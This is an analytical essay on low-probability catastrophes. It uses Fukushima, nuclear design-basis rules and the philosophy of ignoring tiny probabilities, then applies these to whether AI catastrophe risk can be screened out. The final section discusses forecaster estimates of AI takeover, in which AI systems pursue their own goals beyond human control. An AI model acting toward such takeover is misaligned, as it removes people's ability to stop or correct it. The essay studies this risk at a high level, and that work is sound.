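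Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, agree that the accident could have been prevented. Acton and Hibbs are more cautious about the forecast because warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, and write only that good practice "might" have predicted the wave. They are confident, though, that a plant with well-protected power supplies would have survived it. A correct estimate of the wave's frequency would have helped, but this protection would have worked without one.

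### Layers, margins and portable pumps

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. At a reactor, the layers include steps to prevent faults, redundant safety systems of different designs, physical barriers around the fuel, and emergency plans. Nourbakhsh explains in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that engineers have used defence in depth mainly to compensate for what they do not know about accidents. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic has a similar purpose.

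The flood at Le Blayais in France in December 1999 shows how a second layer of protection can make up for a mistake in the first. A high tide, a storm surge and wind-driven waves together overwhelmed the plant's sea walls. Macleod and Thompson report that the designers had overlooked this combination. A safety review in 1998 had called for higher walls, but the work was not due until 2002. Like TEPCO, the French had misjudged the hazard and put off the remedy, but their diesel generators kept running and the reactors stayed cool.

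Layers of protection help only if the same event cannot disable them all. Fukushima Daiichi had 12 emergency generators in service, which would have been ample if they had failed independently. Acton and Hibbs suggest moving generators and batteries uphill or into watertight bunkers, and adding a second way to remove heat in case the seawater pumps fail. An engineer can see the value of these changes from the plant's layout, without knowing how often large tsunamis occur.

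A design margin is the distance between the condition a plant must withstand and the point at which something fails. Acton and Hibbs list four other cases between 1999 and 2011 in which a flood or earthquake exceeded a nuclear plant's design basis: Le Blayais, Madras in India, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan and North Anna in Virginia. The operators shut down every running reactor safely, which suggests that ordinary margins are enough for most such events. At Fukushima, the ground under Units 1 to 4 was less than 4 metres above the latest accepted estimate of the wave height, and that estimate was about 7 metres too low.

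Analysts can test for a cliff edge by increasing the assumed severity of the flood or earthquake in steps past the design level and noting what stops working at each step. For Units 1 to 4, the test would have looked roughly like this.

| Water level | What the water reaches |
|---|---|
| Below 4 m | No essential equipment |
| 4 to 10 m | The seawater pumps, which also cool most of the diesel generators |
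| Above 10 m | The buildings that hold the generators, batteries and switchgear |

The test requires no frequency, but somebody has to act on the result. TEPCO and NISA already knew about the last row in 2006.

Portable equipment is useful because nobody has to predict which accident will require it. A pump on a trailer can supply water no matter what destroyed the permanent pumps, as long as it survives and the crew can connect it. At Fukushima, workers had to search the site for cables and batteries, including batteries from their own cars, and connect them to instruments in the dark. Even equipment that arrives in time can be destroyed, as when the explosion at Unit 1 destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had laid to Unit 2. Acton and Hibbs conclude that operators must prepare and practise such measures and be able to carry them out with what is already on the site.

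### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements include a formal category, design extension conditions, for accidents beyond the traditional design basis. It covers both accidents in which the fuel stays largely intact, such as a station blackout that the crew controls, and accidents in which the core melts. The designer must include equipment to prevent or limit both kinds and show that releases would stay within acceptable limits, but may use realistic calculations instead of the pessimistic ones required for the design basis.

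The main advantage over a simple cutoff is that designers must assume that a core melts, even if they have calculated that this is very unlikely, and must provide for the molten fuel, the hydrogen and the pressure in the containment building. The choice of which other accidents to include in the category still depends on engineering judgement and risk studies, so estimates are still needed.

Some accidents would release so much radioactive material, so early, that no reasonable equipment could contain them. Designers must "practically eliminate" these accidents, either by making them physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. For example, if no pipe enters a fuel storage pool below the top of the fuel, a broken pipe cannot drain the pool far enough to uncover the fuel. If molten fuel could burst out of the reactor vessel under high pressure,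 designers can add dedicated valves to lower the pressure first.

The second route again depends on the frequency estimate. Europe's nuclear regulators have therefore agreed that a designer cannot claim practical elimination just because a calculated probability is below a general cutoff. They also expect the designer to make any further reasonable improvements. This is close to the British standard for "incredibility of failure".

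In the United States, a task force led by NRC Commissioner George Apostolakis similarly recommended a "design-enhancement" category for accidents beyond the design basis. The NRC did not create the category, although the definitions it proposed in 2026 would require realistic analysis of events with frequencies as low as one in a million per year.

### Three American additions to the design basis

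The NRC has instead written separate rules for particular events. The first, 10 CFR 50.62 (1984), covers reactors that fail to shut down when a routine disturbance requires it. In February 1983, automatic shutdown failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey because both electrical breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. If the breakers' failures had been independent, the chance of both failing would have been tiny.

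The rule requires equipment designed differently from the normal shutdown system. At pressurised water reactors, for example, this equipment must automatically start the backup feedwater pumps and stop the turbine. Boiling water reactors need a second way to insert the control rods, among other measures. An owner cannot avoid these requirements just by calculating a low failure rate for the normal system.

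The second rule, 10 CFR 50.63, followed in 1988 and requires every plant to be able to survive a station blackout for a set time, usually four or eight hours. The NRC adopted it after risk studies found that blackouts contributed a large share of the danger at some plants. The NRC's decision was almost the opposite of NISA's. The required time still depends on estimates, including how often the grid fails at the site and how long repairs usually take. A disaster that wrecks the grid and floods the generators can cause a much longer blackout.

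The third rule, 10 CFR 50.155, made permanent the orders that the NRC issued in March 2012 in response to Fukushima. The plant owner must have a strategy for coping if the plant loses all alternating current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time, whatever natural event causes the loss. The crew first uses installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally supplies from elsewhere. The rule also requires instruments that show the water level in the spent fuel pool.

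Another part of the rule requires plans for keeping fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. This requirement came from a security order issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NAIIC thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the American measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them. Measures designed for a terrorist attack might therefore have protected the plant from a tsunami that TEPCO considered unrealistic.

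### The dispute over re-evaluated floods and earthquakes

After Fukushima, the NRC asked every American plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods. At many plants the new figures were higher than those used in the original design. NRC staff drafted a version of 10 CFR 50.155 that would have required the emergency strategies to cope with the recalculated hazards.

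In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Addenda* (2018) also lists staffing, communications and drill requirements among the deletions, although NRC guidance still covers them. The final rule requires owners to provide reasonable protection for the emergency equipment against natural events of the size assumed in the plant's original design basis. A larger flood could therefore disable both the permanent pumps and the portable ones meant to replace them.

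Commissioner Jeff Baran, who voted against the change, objected that plants would be preparing for outdated hazards when they had newer figures. The majority preferred to consider the new hazards plant by plant, and the NRC could still order improvements it could justify. Owners had also been voluntarily checking their strategies against the re-evaluated hazards, using NRC-approved guidance. The change may therefore have made little practical difference in 2019, but its long-term effect could be larger because an owner can abandon a voluntary measure more easily than a legal duty.

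Besides frequency, the dispute was about whether owners should have to use the best available estimate. Baran wanted them to use it, while the majority wanted a case-by-case justification before making it binding. If a site has a place that a flood well above either estimate could not reach, storing portable equipment there would be the safest approach.

### Cost, complexity and attention

Under American law, the NRC does not consider cost when a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, a term that Congress left the NRC to define. For improvements beyond that level, the agency can weigh costs against benefits. The NRC treated the 2012 order on emergency strategies as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the equipment was worth the price.

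The later regulatory analysis does not settle that question either. NRC estimates that 10 CFR 50.155 adds $7.2 million in costs, or about $110,000 for each of 65 sites to review the rule and make small changes to their paperwork. The analysis treats the cost of following the earlier orders as sunk and puts no dollar value on the benefits. The $7.2 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of turning the orders into a rule, but a poor guide to the cost of the protection itself.

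Extra equipment can also create new dangers. It needs maintenance, storage and trained staff, and connections between systems can spread an accident as well as help control one. At Fukushima, hydrogen from Unit 3 appears to have flowed through a shared venting system and exploded in Unit 4, whose reactor was not running. Engineers often count equipment shared by several reactors as an extra layer of safety, but the IAEA study warns that this usually assumes an accident at only one reactor at a time.

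Attention is also limited. Acton and Hibbs found that Japan's nuclear industry had concentrated on earthquakes to the exclusion of other dangers, and NISA gave tsunamis a lower priority when it ordered safety checks. In 2007 the NRC's safety advisers feared that a proposal to analyse accidents with very low radiation doses would draw effort away from accidents that could do more harm. In 1999 they had also asked for limits on defence in depth that depended on how uncertain the risk was. Nourbakhsh suggests relying on calculated risk where uncertainty and possible harm are both low, and on layers of protection where both are high.

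The cost of a measure determines how much its owner needs to know about frequency. In an invented example, a flood would cause $200 billion of damage at a plant with 30 years left to run, and any one of three measures would prevent all the damage. Dividing each measure's cost by $200 billion and by 30 years gives the lowest annual flood frequency at which the measure pays for itself, ignoring interest.

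| Measure | Cost | Pays for itself if the flood is at least as frequent as |
|---|---|---|
| High sea wall | $600 million | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Watertight rooms for power supplies | $60 million | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Portable pumps and generators on high ground | $6 million | 1 in a million per year |

An owner who accepted TEPCO's 2006 range of one in a million to one in 100,000 per year would buy the portable equipment and reject the wall. The watertight rooms would be worthwhile only at the top of that range. At one in 1,000 per year, any of the three would be worth buying. The owner still needs a good frequency estimate before spending $600 million on the wall, but the portable equipment, which is the cheapest measure, is worth buying even if the estimate is a thousand times too low.

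## Whether it is rational to ignore a small enough probability

Analysts can defend a frequency cutoff by arguing that their time is limited or, more boldly, that a small enough probability does not matter. Philosophers call the second view the de minimis principle, under which people choosing between actions may treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Its main rival is expected value theory, under which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total.

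Suppose a factory has a one in 100,000 chance, over its remaining life, of an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage, and a $50,000 valve would prevent it. The expected loss is $10 billion divided by 100,000, or $100,000, so an owner who follows expected value buys the valve. An owner who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 counts the loss as zero and doesn't buy it. That owner would also refuse the valve if the damage were $10 trillion, because the threshold is the same however large the loss.

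### Three proposed thresholds

The principle began as an answer to a puzzle about gambling. In the doctoral philosophy thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) traces it to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In a modern version of Bernoulli's game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4), and there is no limit to the number of endings, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet it would be foolish to pay a life's savings to play. Bernoulli proposed ignoring the very unlikely endings. With a threshold of one in 10,000, only the first 13 endings count, and the game is worth about $13.

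Later writers proposed specific thresholds, which Kosonen collects.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th-century naturalist | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
| Condorcet, 18th-century mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day |
| Bradley Monton, philosopher, 2019 | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A coin landing tails about 50 times in a row |

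Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times higher than Monton's. Buffon reasoned that sensible people ignore the chance of dying today. They do, but for a man of 56 that daily chance adds up to about 3.6% over a year, which gives him good reason to write a will.

Monton argues that people ought to ignore sufficiently small probabilities and that each person may set the threshold, within reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits ignoring them but does not require it. Monton's main reason is that "one only lives once", so a person may refuse a gamble that will probably make life go badly, however good its expected value. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay written to help charitable donors deal with uncertainty, illustrates the point with a choice between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble. The gamble has a one in 1,000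 chance of winning 1 million and otherwise loses 10, so its expected value is 990.01. Someone who could play millions of times should take the gamble, but a person with a single chance may reasonably prefer the 990.

This is a fair point about one-off choices, but it is weaker for hazardous industries, where companies take similar small risks at many plants for decades.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a story that has become the standard case against giving every probability its full weight. A stranger asks Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises in return a thousand quadrillion happy days in the "Seventh Dimension". Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise even a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is well worth ten livres. If Pascal is more sceptical than that, the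 stranger can promise more.

The problem extends beyond muggers, because somebody can imagine a tiny chance of a vast benefit or disaster from almost any action. These chances could then outweigh every ordinary consideration in every decision. A person who disregards probabilities below a threshold can ignore the mugger and keep the money.

Pascal could also refuse the mugger without using a threshold. He could hold that the probability of the mugger keeping a promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, or that the value of happy days has an upper limit. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" reply that they consider consistent with classical decision theory.

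Rare accidents also differ from the stranger's promise. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that airline pilots practise for emergencies they will probably never face, and that people admire them for it. Perhaps only about one in a million buildings collapses each year, but the rate is that low because designers, builders and inspectors work to prevent collapses. If they all treated the chance as zero and stopped that work, the rate would rise.

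### Small chances that many people share

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepts that people can usually ignore a very small chance. He makes exceptions for choices that could affect very many people and for chances that people take very many times, because the large number then makes up for the small probability. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor with many components, each of which has a one in a million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. In a hypothetical fleet of 400 reactors with 100 such components each, people would run this risk 40,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every 25 days.

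Kosonen describes a case in which someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Suppose the crowd has 80,000 people and the falling bullet has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting any particular person. The chance that it hits somebody is then 80%. Yet under Buffon's threshold, each person can ignore their own risk and enjoy the excitement, so the shot seems to be good for everybody.

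The same problem can arise when many people could each help a little. Rethink Priorities describes an asteroid heading for Earth and a billion people who could each fire a missile at a moderate cost. Each missile has a one in a billion chance of stopping the asteroid. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile works is about 63%. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The disaster in this example is very likely, but each person's chance of preventing it is tiny. Thornley (2026) applies this distinction to work on AI safety in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

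One solution is for each person to consider the chance that the whole group succeeds. Kosonen notes that this has an odd result. Whether someone should fire a missile would then depend on how many other people have one, even if those people are far away and their missiles work or fail independently.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a de minimis threshold should not be part of a theory of how people ought to decide. In their view, people who apply one will either ignore risks they should not ignore, even when someone is certain to die, or find that they lack the information and mental capacity to use it. In the gunshot example, the man with the gun could avoid the first problem by considering everyone's risk together, but doing this for every decision would require knowing about an enormous number of other risks.

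### What exactly to ignore

Anyone who uses a threshold must also decide which probabilities to compare with it. The simplest rule is to ignore each outcome whose probability is below the threshold, but Pruss (2022) describes a game in which this would mean ignoring every outcome. A computer picks a whole number at random, from −1 up to some very large number, and the player wins that many dollars, or loses one dollar if the number is −1. If the largest number is a million, the average prize is about $500,000, but each outcome has a probability of only about one in a million. As with aircraft crashes and turbine fragments, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities.

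The simple rule also treats a free ticket with a one in 100,000 chance of winning $1 million as no better than nothing. Its defenders can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so that a person takes the ticket. But Kosonen shows that this fix fails in other cases. In one, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is set at 3% to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Number picked | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
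|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A for every number, and $90 more for one of them. The $100 prize has a probability of 1% in A and 2% in B, so a person using the threshold drops it from both and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. A then has an expected value of $5.05 and B $5.00. The person therefore chooses A, the worse gamble, and a tie-breaking rule would not change this because the two values differ.

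Another version ignores unlikely events instead of unlikely prizes. This can lead people to prefer gambles in a circle. Suppose a person ignores any event with a probability below 2%, and the machine has a 1% chance of picking 1 and a 1% chance of picking 2. Gamble A pays $1,000 if the machine picks 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 if the machine picks 1 and otherwise $1. The person prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 counts and is worth $20. The person prefers B to C, because the person ignores the 1% chance of $1,000 and so treats C as paying $1. But the person also prefers C to A. These two gambles pay the same on 1 and different amounts on 2, so 1 and 2 count as separate events. Each has a probability of only 1%, so the person ignores both and compares the remaining payoffs, which are $1 for C and nothing for A.

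Kosonen considers "tail discounting" more plausible, as do Beckstead and Thomas (2023) in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Under this approach, a person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at both ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 10,000, a person playing Pruss's game would ignore roughly the 100 lowest and 100 highest prizes, and the game would still be worth about $500,000.

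Tail discounting can still lead a person to waste money. Suppose Ana uses a threshold of one in 10,000 and has a one in ten chance of being offered a choice tomorrow between $10 and a lottery ticket with a one in 5,000 chance of winning $1 million. If she gets the choice, she will take the ticket, because its chance of winning is above the threshold. But today the chance that she will get the ticket and win is one in 50,000, which she ignores, so she would rather plan to take the $10. She would therefore pay 50 cents today to remove the ticket from tomorrow's choice, even though she could choose the $10 tomorrow for free.

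Philosophers call such a trap a money pump. Kosonen explains that it works because adding an earlier stage to a gamble can push any probability below the threshold. Kosonen concludes that these problems undermine discounting small probabilities as a theory of rational choice, but also finds serious faults in every alternative.

### The devil's bargain

Beckstead and Thomas explain why every approach has a drawback. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten happy years. Each further swap multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

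| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 9,205 | 10^9,205 | Just over 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like a good deal, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

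- **Recklessness.** A person should give up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- **Timidity.** In some cases a person may refuse to accept a slight fall in the probability of a benefit, however much larger the benefit becomes.
- **Non-transitivity.** One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

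Expected value theory is reckless if value has no upper limit. The de minimis principle is a form of timidity, and it works awkwardly in the case of the devil's offers. A person with Buffon's threshold accepts the first 9,205 swaps and refuses the next one, although it is no worse a bargain than the others. By then the ticket has only about a one in 10,000 chance of working, so the threshold stops the trading far too late to help. A higher threshold would stop it sooner, but the person would then have to ignore larger risks in the rest of life. Some philosophers suggest letting the threshold be vague, which makes the last refusal less abrupt but still leaves the person with a ticket that is very unlikely to work.

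Other forms of timidity have their own problems. If value has an upper limit, the importance of an action can depend on events it cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people might then count as trivial because things had gone very well in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson (2020) prefers the reckless option in *In defence of fanaticism*.

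Beckstead and Thomas also consider losses, such as years of suffering, and think their arguments against timidity are, if anything, stronger there. Safety analysis is about losses, so Pascal's reason for turning down a stranger's enormous promise does not automatically justify ignoring an enormous harm.

Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, although rationality rules out the most sweeping versions of both recklessness and its opposite. Tarsney thinks that, in practice, anyone who accepts one minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, and so must sometimes give great weight to small probabilities. On this view, people may depart from expected value only in sufficiently extreme cases. If Tarsney is right, a general threshold as high as Buffon's is hard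 to defend.

### Known chances and vague guesses

Rethink Priorities defends a narrower kind of discounting. It argues that people have little reason to ignore small chances they know, but may sometimes ignore a small probability when their evidence is too coarse to support any definite figure. A roulette player at a well-run casino knows that the chance of any one number is 1 in 38, whereas Pascal's evidence about the stranger cannot settle whether the right figure is one in a quadrillion or a thousand times less. The threshold is then less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is.

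This is a good reason to ignore the stranger, but a poor one to drop an accident from a safety analysis. If the analyst can't tell from the evidence whether the probability is one in 10 million or one in 10,000, they don't know that the accident is below the cutoff. Under the reactor guideline NEI 18-04, uncertainty is a reason to keep an event sequence in the analysis.

### A rule for saving effort

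An organisation can reject the de minimis principle and still use a cutoff, because analysis costs money. Suppose a detailed study costs $50,000, and an accident has a frequency of one in 10 million per year at a plant with 40 years left to run. If the accident would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected loss over the plant's life is $4,000, so an owner who follows expected value would skip the study, even if it would lead to a free and perfect remedy. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $4 million, and the study may well be worthwhile. The owner does not treat the probability as zero in either case. The owner needs at least a rough idea of the consequences, though, so a cutoff based on frequency alone is justified only where something else limits the possible harm.

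Many of the philosophical objections are weak against this kind of rule. The exact threshold may be arbitrary, but so is the closing date for job applications, and both are useful. Analysts who stop studying an accident are not claiming that it is impossible, so they can still accept a free improvement that makes it less likely.

Parfit's objection still applies, but the organisation can answer it by keeping a list of the events it drops and adding up their frequencies. In the invented version of his example, the engineers would find that their 40,000 negligible risks added up to a 4% chance of catastrophe each day. They would also have to review the list when they get new data or change the plant, since a dropped event may now be above the cutoff.

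Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, restate their original criticism as a dilemma, in which the principle has problems whether it is applied locally or globally. Aven and Seif had responded to the original criticism by defending the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. Keeping a list of dropped events with a running total partly satisfies both sides, because it gives analysts a workable rule while limiting how much they can ignore in total. But if nobody keeps the list, the organisation is treating the dropped events as impossible, even if it only meant to save time.

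## The argument that catastrophic AI outcomes are too unlikely to address

Some critics of AI safety work argue that an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to be worth planning for. They assume that its probability is below some cutoff and that it is acceptable to leave out hazards below that cutoff. An analyst who drops a meteorite strike from a reactor study reasons the same way.

Safety engineers accept the second premise only with conditions. For example, a US reactor analyst cannot screen out a vessel rupture on frequency alone, and an aircraft designer must analyse a catastrophic failure before calling it extremely improbable.

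The first premise depends on the evidence about AI. Some of its defenders think the probability of catastrophe is low. Others think nobody can estimate that probability reliably, so it gives governments no reason to act. Still others point out that no AI system has ever caused such a disaster. The first two defences conflict, because a person who thinks no estimate is reliable cannot also rely on a low one.

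"Catastrophe" can mean several things. Forecasters have estimated the chance of human extinction, of a disaster that kills more than 10% of people, and of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

### What forecasters estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in those threats and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

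The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite both figures, but distrust them, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology.

Spread evenly over 78 years, the typical superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is about 5 in 100,000 per year. That is 100 times the lowest cutoff in the reactor guideline NEI 18-04, which is 5 in 10 million per year. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 falls below that cutoff only if it is less than about one in 26,000. Some participants' estimates were that low. About one in 20 of those who gave a figure above zero put the chance at around one in a million or less, and seven gave exactly zero.

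In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about a broader kind of disaster. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is much more worried. In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says that Christiano is speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk of a takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A week earlier, Christiano had said in a lecture that a takeover within three years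 was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Average per year | Multiple of the lowest reactor cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 5 in 100,000 | 100 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 4 in 10,000 | 800 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die by 2100 | 2% | 3 in 10,000 | 500 |
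| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die by 2100 | 10% | 1.4 in 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover within a year | About 10% | 1 in 10 | 200,000 |

The rows estimate different outcomes, so differences between them are not necessarily disagreements. But every estimate is well above the cutoff, and all except the first are above one in 10,000 per year, the threshold for design basis events at US reactors. A reactor applicant would still have to analyse an event at the superforecasters' frequency, though with realistic instead of pessimistic methods.

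The yearly averages are a simplification, since the risk presumably depends on how capable AI becomes. The 2022 superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction when the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070.

The claim of low probability is even weaker for smaller disasters. The 2026 panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

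### Sceptics who put the risk near zero

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks current systems are not clever enough to control humanity and mostly reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software. He also expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate people.

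In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term that does harm when it dominates public debate.

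An argument of this kind can be a very good reason to drop a hazard. A reactor analyst can leave out a tsunami at a plant far inland without estimating its frequency, because the water cannot get there. The argument about AI is less secure, because although not knowing how to build something is a reason to doubt that it will arrive soon, inventors have often been in that position shortly before they succeeded. Forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then.

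A reader who finds LeCun persuasive should still allow for the chance that his argument is wrong. Suppose the reader is 95% sure of the argument and thinks that, if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 1%. The overall chance is then at least 0.05%, or about 7 in a million per year, which is 14 times the lowest reactor cutoff. To get below that cutoff, the reader would have to be more than 99.6% sure of the argument.

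LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Jets are safe partly because manufacturers have to analyse catastrophic failures first, so the comparison supports doing that analysis for AI more than skipping it.

### Whether any estimate is reliable

Narayanan and Kapoor object to both high and low estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" considers three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to someone who doubts it.

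Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, but forecasters have no similar past cases for human extinction caused by AI. They have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people instead, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

The forecaster could instead work from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

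That leaves personal judgement, and the forecasters disagree enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anybody might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

A good record on other questions would not tell us much about how well someone forecasts rare events, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating them. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Determining which is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Only 38 questions from the tournament have been settled so far, and the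 institute found no correlation between accuracy on those and beliefs about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but low estimates are also hard to check. A forecaster who assigned a one-in-a-million chance to events with a real chance of one in 1,000 would usually look accurate through hundreds of forecasts.

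They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, because a costly restriction needs a justification that the public can examine, and an expert's hunch does not provide one. They still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, disagreed in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader who commented on the original essay may have made the best reply. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions would increase the risk, as they also claim. The reader suggested that policies should help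 on balance whether the risk is high or low.

Another commenter pointed out that when a forecast already allows for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, the risk stays low only while those efforts continue, as with collapsing buildings. Some members of the 2026 panel gave low figures because they expected early disasters to frighten governments into acting. If a government took those figures as a reason not to act, the assumption behind them would no longer hold.

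The estimates are unreliable, which weakens any policy that rests on a single number, whether 10% or 0.001%. Their unreliability does not support leaving the hazard out of an analysis, because that requires showing that its probability is low. Under NEI 18-04, a poorly understood event sequence likewise stays in the analysis. Keeping a hazard in is also a much smaller step than restricting an industry and requires less evidence.

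Narayanan and Kapoor themselves do not treat the hazard as negligible. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their view that AI is a "normal technology" unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves, but he thinks people should take that possibility seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences, with most emphasis on society's ability to withstand harm.

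### What a record without a catastrophe shows

No AI system has taken over a country or killed millions of people. But general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, and four years without an event gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.75 events per year on the rate. The record is therefore consistent with nearly any estimate in the table. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would still have been 66%. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

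The bound also assumes that the systems stayed the same throughout the period observed. The AI systems of 2022 could not have taken over anything, so their safety record is poor evidence about the systems of 2027.

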